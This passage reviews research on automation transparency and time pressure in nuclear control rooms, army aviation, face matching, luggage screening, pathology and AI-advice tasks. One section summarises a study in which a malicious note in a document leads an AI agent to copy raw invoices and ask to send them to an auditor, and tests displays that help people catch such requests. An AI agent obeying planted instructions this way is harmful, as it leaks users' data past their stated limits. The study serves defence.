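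The sources also differ on what impaired detection. Van de Merwe and colleagues attribute the impairment to the displays, but according to Jamieson's 2011 slides, it appeared in a comparison between having the plant automation and not having it. If the slides are accurate, the automation may have caused the impairment instead. The researchers also varied staffing across several reactor units, the overview displays and scenario difficulty in the same experiment, which makes any single effect harder to isolate.

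The lack of benefits is weaker evidence than the fall in detection. Members of a crew influence each other, so an experiment with crews gives fewer independent results than one with the same number of people working alone, and it can easily miss a small improvement. Skraaning and Jamieson rightly limit their conclusion to advising designers to be cautious about extending the transparency principle from components to agents. A more decisive test would use the same agent throughout and show its actions either on a separate screen or beside the equipment it operates.

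### Later work on automation failures

Skraaning and Jamieson have since concentrated on how automation fails. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) distinguishes elementary failures, such as a programming error or loss of power, from systemic ones. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as its designers intended and still cause trouble. For example, it may keep performing its task without detecting a fault elsewhere in the plant, or two automatic systems may work against each other.

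Their newer experiments test operators one at a time on a simulator of a small reactor to learn how systemic failures affect them and what might help them cope. These failures are a difficult case for transparency because if an agent has no information about a fault, even an accurate account of its reasoning will omit the fault. A display could still help by showing which measurements the agent uses, so that operators know what else they need to watch.

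The researchers have not settled on a general answer. The programme of a 2023 meeting organised by IFE, the Norwegian institute where Skraaning works, lists a keynote by Jamieson titled "Should Automation Be Transparent? The Answer Isn't Clear" (IFE, 2023).

### Army pilots and automation that takes over tasks

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested automation that takes over some of a pilot's tasks when workload gets too high and returns them when it gets too low. Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flight hours, used a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks: switching off warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel.

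The system estimated workload from a computer model of how the current tasks interfere with one another, as a substitute for physiological measurements of the pilot. The transparent display had an extra panel showing estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would add or remove automation. Pilots could also use the panel to change some of the system's decision rules, so it gave them more control as well as more information. The opaque display showed only a row of switches.

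The researchers tested each display with two kinds of handoff. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. In forced handoffs, the system made the change itself. Every pilot completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations, in varying order.

Vogl and colleagues report averages that contradict much of what they conclude. They conclude that transparency increased workload, harming multitasking and the monitoring of warning lights, and that opaque displays gave pilots better situation awareness. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. The table combines the two kinds of handoff and presents scores so that higher is better for everything except workload.

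| Measure | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Monitoring of warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Comprehension questions (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection questions (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Workload rating, NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |

All these differences were statistically reliable except the one in rated workload. On these figures, pilots with the transparent display multitasked better, monitored the lights slightly better and anticipated what came next much better, and they did worse only on comprehension.

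The contradiction probably comes from the scoring. Before the analysis, Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. Multitasking efficiency therefore became −0.63 with the opaque display and −0.80 with the transparent one. The opaque display's score is higher, which should mean worse multitasking, but the researchers seem to have interpreted it as better.

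The overall test of workload combined ten measures into seven statistical components and found a reliable difference between the displays (p = 0.002). This does not resolve the problem, because the sign of such a component is arbitrary and the direction of the difference has to come from the original measures. Unless the published averages are wrong, the study does not support hiding information from busy pilots.

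The results on handoffs are more consistent but also need careful interpretation. Pilots scored about 0.84 on comprehension questions with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. However, one of these questions was about which tasks had recently been automated, which is easier to answer if you pressed the switches yourself. Pilots also did much better on the radio task with voluntary handoffs (69 compared with 44), but their scores on perceiving the current situation were somewhat lower. The overall effect of handoff on workload was not reliable.

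The combined measures of trust differed reliably between voluntary and forced handoffs (p = 0.002) but not between displays that differed in transparency (p = 0.098). After correction for multiple tests, the only individual measure that still differed reliably between the handoffs was the time pilots spent looking at the automated fuel task, which was shorter when handoffs were voluntary. Their questionnaire ratings of trust hardly changed. Pilots may have looked less because they trusted the automation more, or because they chose to hand over the fuel task when it needed less watching.

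### What trained operators add to the student experiments

The component-level results are good evidence that transparency can help trained operators. The extra information made crews faster and better at detecting deviations, even though licensed operators already understand how a plant should behave and can infer much of what its automation is doing.

However, expertise does not automatically transfer to new automation. The crews in the third nuclear experiment knew the plant but were unfamiliar with the agent. The pilots had experience in aircraft, but they qualified for the desktop simulation by scoring at least 60% on each task in training, and in this respect were more like students learning a laboratory task than pilots in their own cockpit.

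Results from professional operators can also contradict predictions from simpler experiments. According to the "lumberjack" model, more automation improves routine performance but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2002 simulator experiment in which licensed operators became more aware of the situation as automation of their procedures increased. In a reply to Kaber, another automation researcher, they write that human factors models had shown "little utility" in predicting performance over twenty years of realistic simulator studies. This is a reason to test displays on the people who will use them, although results from one control room may not carry over to another.

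The student experiments are still better for measuring how people decide whether to accept advice, because each student judges many separate recommendations. The nuclear crews responded to events in a continuous process, and the pilots decided who should do a task, not whether a proposed action was right. Neither programme can therefore show whether transparency reduces misuse in the narrow sense of accepting wrong advice.

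### Were the operators short of time?

In the component-level experiments, crews responded faster to upsets when the automation was more transparent, which suggests that transparency could be valuable in an emergency. But neither programme varied the time available, so the results cannot show whether the benefit grows or shrinks when crews have less time.

The plant-wide agent reduced time pressure by pausing when it detected a problem. For those problems, the crew could study the display while the agent held the plant steady, so a lack of reading time is unlikely to explain the absence of a clear benefit. An agent that kept acting while operators read would be a harder test, and closer to the situation on a ship approaching another vessel.

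The pilots had less time, because each warning light went out after five seconds if they did not respond, while their other tasks continued. This setup resembles the second-task experiment with students, in which transparency sped up decisions without improving accuracy. The pilots' averages are more encouraging, but both displays were tested only with the five-second limit. Repeating the sessions with a ten-second limit would show whether the panel helps pilots specifically when time is short or at any pace.

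## Time pressure and reliance on AI advice in checking tasks

Unlike the nuclear and aviation researchers, several research groups have varied the time available to people who use AI advice. Their participants saw an AI system's answer in checking tasks, such as judging whether two photographs showed the same person or whether a bag contained a weapon. Most of these groups changed the time limit but not the display, so their experiments show how time pressure affects the use of advice, but not whether a more transparent display would help.

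*Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring how much programmers depend on AI tools, says there is "robust" evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools. Most of the experiments below support this. But people in a hurry may follow an aid more often and still make better decisions, so more reliance is not always a problem.

### Relying more and judging worse

People who accept more wrong advice, as in the Australian experiment of 2021, may be agreeing more in general or judging the advice less well. In an invented example, an AI system gives a passport officer correct advice on 90 of 100 travellers. An unhurried officer accepts 80% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, and gets 79 travellers right. If haste only makes the officer agree more, and they accept 90% of the correct advice and 47% of the wrong advice, the total rises to 86. If haste weakens the officer's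 judgement, and they accept 74% of the correct advice and 38% of the wrong advice, the total falls to 73.

Agreeing with an aid more often under time pressure makes sense if the aid is more accurate than a hurried person working alone, as it was in a face-matching experiment. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether both showed the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer. The system was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and the researchers told participants this. The accuracy rates without advice in the table are calculated from the published averages.

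| Viewing time | Correct without advice | Correct with advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |

Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered participants' accuracy by almost five percentage points without advice and by about two with it, so the aid offset roughly half of the harm. The system never gave reasons for its answers, so this benefit came from the advice alone. Accepting every answer would have made participants right on 92.3% of face pairs at any time limit, so even the hurried ones relied on the system too little. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that participants found easier, showed the same pattern, but the differences could have been due to chance.

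Changed answers rose partly because hurried participants made more mistakes on their own, so an accurate system's advice contradicted their answers more often and gave them more reasons to change their minds.

The effect on misuse is less clear. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the share of correct answers by 31% in the ten-second block, 45% in the five-second block and 44% in the two-second block. These differences were not statistically reliable, and each block contained only two pairs with wrong advice. Across all blocks, the published counts imply that when advice contradicted participants, they deferred to it about half the time if it was correct and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. Even with ten seconds, they were poor at distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

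Hua and colleagues cite reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller at passport control. People without a time limit usually compare two faces in five or six seconds, so an officer with 40 seconds should have enough time for the comparison if other checks don't use it up. The officer can also look at the traveller again after seeing the system's answer. Participants in the experiment had unlimited time to respond, but they could no longer see the faces, so they couldn't check the advice. The two-second results therefore show what people do with weak evidence more than what they do when they have too little time to check advice.

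### When the aid is no better than the person

Participants in a luggage-screening experiment had less to gain from their aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices had either five or ten seconds to look for a gun or knife in each X-ray image. For half of the 240 images, an aid indicated whether the bag contained a threat, but not where. It was right 85% of the time.

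Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly when they had ten seconds and 83.7% when they had five. They were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). The aid did not change the effect of the shorter time limit, and the researchers found no sign that hurried participants relied on it more. It was reasonable not to rely on it more, since people who could find the weapons themselves had little to gain from an aid that was wrong on about one bag in seven.

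Earlier experiments found greater reliance under time pressure, but Rieger and colleagues point out that those experiments used much tighter limits. Participants given five seconds took about three on average to make a correct decision. They were also about as accurate as the aid, so agreeing with it more would have barely changed their accuracy.

Sensitivity, which here means how well participants told dangerous bags from safe ones, fell from 2.81 with ten seconds to 1.96 with five. It is not comparable with the sensitivity to wrong advice in the vehicle experiments. Most of the loss came from missed weapons, with accuracy falling by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on safe bags. But the researchers counted a late answer as "no threat", which is wrong for a bag with a weapon and correct for a safe one, so the scoring may explain some of the difference.

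### What hurried people check

The luggage experiment also recorded how people searched. Participants saw the whole X-ray for a fifth of a second and then had to uncover it through a small window they moved with the mouse. This record is cruder than eye tracking because it shows which parts of the image were visible but not where people looked within them.

Participants uncovered 27% of the screen when there was a weapon, since they could stop once they found it, and 47% when there was none. This difference was 22.7 percentage points when they had ten seconds and 16.8 when they had five. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hurried participants gave up sooner on bags in which they had found nothing. Participants also moved the window faster when they had five seconds, uncovering 14.7% of the screen per second compared with 11.3% when they had ten.

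The aid had a similar effect on the search, reducing the same gap from 22.0 points to 18.0. Time pressure and automated advice can therefore both lead people to stop looking early. This fits the simple explanation for the vehicle experiment with 12- and 25-second limits, which is that hurried participants had too little time to search the map for conditions the Recommender had missed.

Looking in the right place first also mattered more under time pressure. In the luggage experiment, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds, participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, but with ten seconds the location made no difference. An aid that marked the suspicious area might help a hurried screener more than a general warning would, but it could also draw attention away from a weapon it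 missed.

Pathologists who have to estimate a quantity can't stop after finding a single object. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown. The image began to blur after 7.5 seconds, but the experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

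The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight on advice = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was reliably higher with a countdown (0.55) than without one (0.49). In the example, this would move the final estimate from just under 50% to 51%.

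Some of this small increase may not reflect reliance on the AI. Experts' estimates vary from one occasion to the next, and the formula counts any change as a response to the advice. An expert who ignored the AI and changed their estimate from 40% to 30% would get a weight of 0.25, even though the new estimate is further from the advice. If the countdown made estimates less consistent, it could have raised the average weight without making experts more willing to follow the AI.

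*Stuck on Suggestions*, a further analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI made the experts more accurate and reduced the harm that the countdown did when they worked alone. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. The countdown did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Greater reliance helped on average but made the worst cases worse, which matters if a patient's treatment depends on a threshold for tumour cells. The AI always came with an explanation (sample cells and coloured dots marking the cells it had counted), so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation limited the damage.

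### Advice before or after a first judgement

The order in which people see the problem and the advice can change the effect of a deadline. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had participants prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation at once, some saw it after giving their own answer, and some had no AI. Each recommendation came with an intermediate symptom that explained it and was easy to check.

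In the second of two experiments, each of the 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, either with or without on-screen timers. One timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could take longer. A medicine that worked but was not the best earned half a point, and the AI alone scored 70% by this measure. The table leaves out a group that received a random mixture of the three arrangements.

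| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong or second-best advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 66% | 86 | |
| No AI, timers | 51% | 44 | |
| Advice first, no timers | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, timers | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice second, no timers | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Advice second, timers | 76% | 55 | 44% |

With timers, participants who saw the advice first followed flawed advice much more often, but their score fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without an AI. This may be because they also accepted more good advice, or because they followed bad advice on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway. Since people with timers scored only 51% alone, relying on an AI that scored 70% was sensible.

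Seeing the advice first also saved time. At these average speeds, a participant with timers who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, compared with 22 puzzles and 17 points for someone who saw it second. A doctor with a long queue might reasonably prefer to see the advice first. An operator deciding whether to fire on one aircraft gains nothing from the extra speed once the decision meets the deadline, and should care more about the higher rate of misuse.

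Exploratory results suggest that the best time to show advice depends on the person. Among participants who tended to follow flawed advice, those with timers scored about 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. Participants less inclined to follow flawed advice did about as well either way, so making them answer first only slowed them down.

An earlier experiment by the same group, with 159 people, found no reliable increase in misuse. The timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes, and people who had worked with them stayed fast after the timers were gone. If operators carry over habits in this way, a rushed shift could affect how carefully they check advice during a quieter one.

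Time pressure can increase or reduce people's reliance on AI advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises two experiments with apparently opposite results. In one, by Rastogi and others, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, by Cao and others, participants made their own decision first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. Both results make sense if hurried people stay close to whatever they considered first.

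The face-matching participants also answered before they saw the advice, but they changed their answers more often when they had less time. The results probably differ because Hua and colleagues limited the time for looking at the faces but not the time for considering the advice. Participants' first judgements were weaker, and they had as long as they wanted to revise them.

Taking longer does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected more of an AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. They seem to have been more reluctant to agree with the AI in general rather than better at spotting its errors. However, the study did not assign decision times, so people may have taken longer because they already doubted the AI.

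### Adding an explanation

The experiments on faces, luggage, tissue and aliens varied time but not how much the system explained. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first judged each review without help, then saw an AI's answer and gave a final judgement. One group got no explanation, another saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted, and a third read a short justification written by ChatGPT.

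Every participant judged eight reviews under each of three sets of rules. Under the basic rules, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Under another set, they also lost 80 cents for each mistake. Under the time limit, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews, so following it was no better than guessing.

Haduong and Smith measured how often correct advice led people to fix a wrong answer, and how often people kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. Among participants with the ChatGPT text, both rates fell significantly under the time limit. This is evidence that time pressure made them worse at telling good advice from bad. If it had only made them agree with the AI more, they would have given up more correct answers but also fixed more wrong ones. The researchers, however, attribute the result to heavier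 reliance on the AI.

Both measures also fell with highlighted words, though less clearly. Without an explanation, the time limit had little effect on how often people fixed their mistakes, but it made them give up more correct answers. The evidence is limited because each person received only four pieces of wrong advice under each set of rules. When the researchers modelled all the groups together, only the drop in resistance to wrong advice was reliable.

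The ChatGPT text improved people's use of advice under the basic rules, but the time limit cancelled this improvement. This is consistent with transparency helping mainly when people have time to use it. Participants with the text still had the best overall accuracy, so it was not harmful on balance. They also lost some of the benefit when mistakes cost them money, which suggests that lack of reading time was not the only cause.

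Participants may also have hurried more than they needed to. They took about 30 seconds per review under the other rules and 20 under the time limit, leaving ten seconds unused on average. A visible countdown can evidently make people stop checking before their time runs out.

A separate AI program judged the reviews, and ChatGPT wrote a plausible reason for whichever answer that program gave. Readers could check the reason against the review, but it did not show how the program had reached its answer, so it was not transparency in the strict sense. The result therefore applies more to fluent justifications than to displays of a system's actual calculations, such as the graphs in the vehicle task.

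Fluent justifications can weaken people's judgement even without a deadline. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, about a student's grades or a person's income. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

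The explanations did not change how often people were right. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones, so the gap between how often they followed correct and wrong predictions shrank. People given the extremely persuasive text took much longer to answer, although their response times varied widely.

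The published response times understate how long reading takes, because the explanation appeared word by word and Marusich and colleagues started the clock only when it was complete. At the average speed of their display, a 100-word explanation would take about six seconds to appear, which is half the time available to someone with a 12-second limit.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as searching email or sending files. Many agents ask the user for permission before they take actions that have effects outside the program. The user then accepts or rejects a proposal, as in the vehicle task, but the reason to reject it may be something that happened several steps earlier.

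*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an allowed recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request itself gives the user no reason to refuse.

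The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays. The first briefly described the next action, and the second added its exact details, such as the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of approving, for instance by stating that the attachment contained data from the raw invoices. Sensitivity and bias in the table are calculated from the average approval rates.

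| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | −0.76 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | −0.19 |

More information made people less inclined to approve requests in general, but also better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The advantage of organising the facts is less certain. After adjustment for differences between the scenarios, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the organised display than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People were also about five seconds faster with the organised display.

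Hossain and colleagues varied the information shown and did not report a time limit. The median times suggest that a limit could remove much of the benefit. With a 20-second limit, more than half of the decisions with either of the two fullest displays would have been unfinished, while most of those with the brief description would have been complete.

A hurried user might do better with only the original restriction and the statement of the consequence. In the invoice example, that statement is 19 words long and takes about five seconds to read. But the user would depend on the software that writes the statement, and in a separate test this software missed 13 of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice a wrong one.

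Operators of AI agents may also run short of time because they get too many approval requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. One remedy is to ask them less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares asking the user about every action, letting a model review actions first, and applying rules the user wrote in advance.

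In that experiment, the reviewing model allowed 8 of 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. A user with three minutes in total would then have 18 seconds per request instead of 10. That is slightly more than the median time people needed with the brief description, but far too little for the full log. The user would never see the eight allowed actions, so they could not catch any mistakes among them.

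## What reviews and pooled analyses show

Experiments on transparency differ so much in their tasks and displays that a single result is a poor guide to other systems. Researchers have looked for a general pattern through systematic reviews, which compare the findings of every study that meets criteria fixed in advance, and meta-analyses, which also combine the results into an average effect. The conclusions of these reviews and meta-analyses range from large benefits to no demonstrable benefit, partly because they included different kinds of study.

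### Seventeen studies, sorted by role

For their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases and found 1,575 separate articles published between 2000 and the start of 2021. They read 59 in full and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. One of the 17 contains all three nuclear experiments. The table shows what happened in each supervisory role as transparency increased.

| | Answering proposals (6 studies) | Supervising and intervening (5) | Only monitoring (6) |
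|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or task performance | Better in three studies, unchanged in one | Mostly better, but worse with the plant-wide nuclear agent | One study, no difference |
| Response time | Faster in two, slower in one, unchanged in one | Mostly faster | One study, no difference |
| Situation awareness | One study; the result depended on the measure | Better or unchanged | Better in one study, otherwise unchanged |
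| Workload | Unchanged | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Mixed |

In the three studies that found better responses to proposals, participants accepted correct advice more often and rejected wrong advice more often. In an air traffic control study, participants also allowed fewer conflicts between aircraft. Airline pilots checked recommended landing sites less often when the planner was more transparent.

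Most of the good results for supervisors come from two research programmes, the nuclear programme and a pair of drone studies by one team. In the drone studies, participants took over when an aircraft met a hazard. The more transparent drones showed their past, present or projected flight path, or sent messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Participants had better situation awareness and lower workload with these drones. A message like this tells the operator which part of the job to take over, so it may save time compared with a longer explanation.

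Results for people who only monitored were weaker. Workload fell when an automated wingman told participants how it was supporting them. But in one study of a squad robot, people's eyes rested longer on the fuller display, which could mean that they were working harder or just that there was more to look at.

Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts, and one did not describe its participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues say the other four used experts, but two of those recruited car drivers. Only the remaining two, one with nuclear operators and one with airline pilots, used professionals in the job being simulated.

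Sample sizes ran from 10 to 176, which makes it risky to count studies for and against transparency. Suppose a more transparent display improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations, and every participant tries both it and a less transparent one. An experiment with ten people would detect the improvement only about one time in five, while one with 176 would almost always detect it. Five small experiments could therefore produce four findings of "no effect" for a display that works. A small experiment that finds a significant benefit will exaggerate it, because with ten people only an observed difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more is significant. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution with the smaller studies. They could not combine the results statistically because some studies reported hardly any statistics.

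In their review, Van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which transparency made decisions less accurate. They list an experiment with an aid called the Recommender as evidence that transparency improved accuracy, but this appears to be the 2021 Australian experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues cite as evidence that transparency reduced it. They could both be right if one addition to the display improved accuracy and another reduced it. Either way, the review is weaker evidence that transparency doesn't harm accuracy than it first appears.

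### Six experiments with one task

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues avoided the difficulty of comparing unlike tasks by pooling six of their own group's experiments, all of which compared low and high transparency on the vehicle task. They did the pooled analysis because their two studies with an adjustable display had not clearly reproduced the group's earlier gains in accuracy.

On average, high transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and increased trust and usability ratings. It also made participants more inclined to agree with the Recommender. It did not reliably change the correct rejection rate, so sensitivity rose because participants accepted more of the correct advice.

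Researchers often express such gains as Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The table lists the statistically reliable effects of high transparency in the two newest of the six experiments. The approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the published effects and sample sizes.

| Effect of high transparency | Cohen's d | 95% interval |
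|---|---|---|
| Higher hit rate, 73 students | 0.43 | 0.19 to 0.67 |
| Higher hit rate, 88 students | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.68 |
| Stronger tendency to agree, 73 students | 0.54 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Faster correct decisions, 88 students | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

These effects are small to moderate. For the 73 students, the hit rate rose by about four percentage points, with an interval of roughly two to six.

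The result of the experiment with 88 students also looks more convincing when pooled with the others. When the researchers compared all three of its displays at once, the difference in sensitivity fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). But the interval for the direct comparison of high with low transparency excluded zero, and the result was close to those of the four earlier experiments. The result of the experiment with 73 students, which mixed the two displays at random, was less consistent with the others. The researchers rightly included it, because averaging only the successes would be misleading.

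All six experiments come from one laboratory and used much the same task and graphs. Their agreement is good evidence that this display works for people like the participants, but much weaker evidence about other displays. The laboratory's results are also unusually favourable. In the experiment with 131 students, transparency improved every outcome for which Tatasciore and colleagues reported an overall effect. They call this notable because the vast majority of earlier studies had not found such consistent benefits.

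### Two wider meta-analyses

In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis of 81 studies. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-supervised, reports the meta-analysis's main effect sizes. "Dependence" means how much people use the automation, and a negative figure for errors is an improvement.

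| Effect of more transparency | All tasks | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If these are ordinary standardised differences, the overall effect on errors is very large, with the average person using the more transparent system making fewer errors than about 84% of people using the less transparent one. When the automation failed, transparency reduced errors less than half as much as in routine operation and increased dependence about four times as much. This resembles the pattern in the vehicle task, where transparency mainly helped people use good advice. However, the routine and failure figures may come from different studies, so the contrast may partly reflect different tasks.

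In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a much more sceptical conclusion. She found 46 eligible experiments, all randomised, of which 30 measured task performance. She sorted comparisons by whether they added one, two, or more than two types of information about the automation to the display. She would therefore not average an experiment that added only the system's reasons with one that added reasons, forecasts and uncertainty.

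In one of her analyses, which covered ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Judging from her slides, these studies added a single type of information. On her project page, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she limits the conclusion to studies comparable to those ten. In her talk, she goes further and finds "little evidence" that transparency is a generally applicable principle.

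The narrower conclusion is better supported. Failing to show an average benefit does not show that there is none, and ten studies may be too few to settle the question. Rajabiyazdi also acknowledges that many experimenters had published too little data to include, and that she had not yet assessed the studies' quality or the risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Such results may be missing from the 81 studies too, which would tend to make their large effects look larger than they are.

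### Why the averages differ

One likely reason is the amount of information added. High transparency in the vehicle task adds several kinds of information at once, while Rajabiyazdi's ten studies apparently added one at a time. A single addition can be useless by itself or even slow people down, as the comparison bars did when they appeared without the calculation. Several additions could therefore work well together even if most of them did not work alone.

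Variation between studies also makes an average less certain. Both Rajabiyazdi and Tatasciore's group used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one experiment to the next. The model gives each experiment the weight

w = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the sampling variance of that experiment's result, which is smaller in larger experiments, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. When the experiments agree closely, τ is near zero and large experiments dominate the average. As they disagree more, τ grows, the weights become more equal, and the average becomes less precise.

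The next table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. Every experiment has a standard error of 0.20, and both sets have the same average effect.

| Invented example | Six similar experiments | Ten varied experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, d | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Spread of true effects, τ | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 95% interval for the average | 0.12 to 0.48 | −0.03 to 0.63 |
| 95% range for the true effect in a new experiment | −0.08 to 0.68 | −0.92 to 1.52 |

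The six similar experiments establish a benefit, but the ten varied ones do not, even though their average is the same. If the researchers had wrongly assumed that all ten measured a single true effect, the interval would have narrowed to 0.18 to 0.42, and they would have concluded that there was a benefit.

The last row, the prediction interval, matters most to a designer. Rajabiyazdi uses it to estimate the effect of making a new system transparent. When the experiments are varied, that effect could be anywhere from serious harm to a very large benefit, even if the average is positive. The interval from the six similar experiments is much narrower, but it applies only to a new experiment of the same kind.

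Averaging over aids of different quality can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. Short compares two experiments that varied both transparency and reliability. In the vehicle task, Gegoff's group found that transparency reduced the effect of reliability on trust. In a simulated coffee factory, Kaltenbach and Dolgov found that transparency increased it. In Short's own experiments, 371 people used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school. The results suggested that seeing the raw data helped most when the forecasts were less reliable, but this was only a trend.

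The reviews also share some of the same experiments. Two earlier reviews covered five experiments each, and two experiments appeared in both. Reviews that cite the same few studies of unmanned vehicles do not each provide independent confirmation.

### Time pressure in the pooled evidence

Only one of the six pooled vehicle experiments is known to have varied the time limit. In that experiment, Tatasciore and Loft compared 12 seconds with 25. It was published in 2024, too late for van de Merwe's review and both 2023 meta-analyses. Van de Merwe and colleagues group their studies by the operator's role, and Rajabiyazdi groups hers by the information added, the number of tasks and the skill required. Neither compares short deadlines with long ones.

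Even the pooled vehicle analysis measures only the display's average effect, not whether the display helps more under a 12-second time limit than under a 25-second one. To pool evidence on that question, researchers would need several experiments that varied both the display and the time limit.

Those experiments would also have to be large. An estimate of mitigation has about twice the margin of error of an estimate of average benefit, and the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so measuring mitigation equally well takes about four times as many people. An experiment that needs 73 students to measure the benefit of a display would need nearly 300 to measure how much the display reduces the harm a deadline does to their performance.
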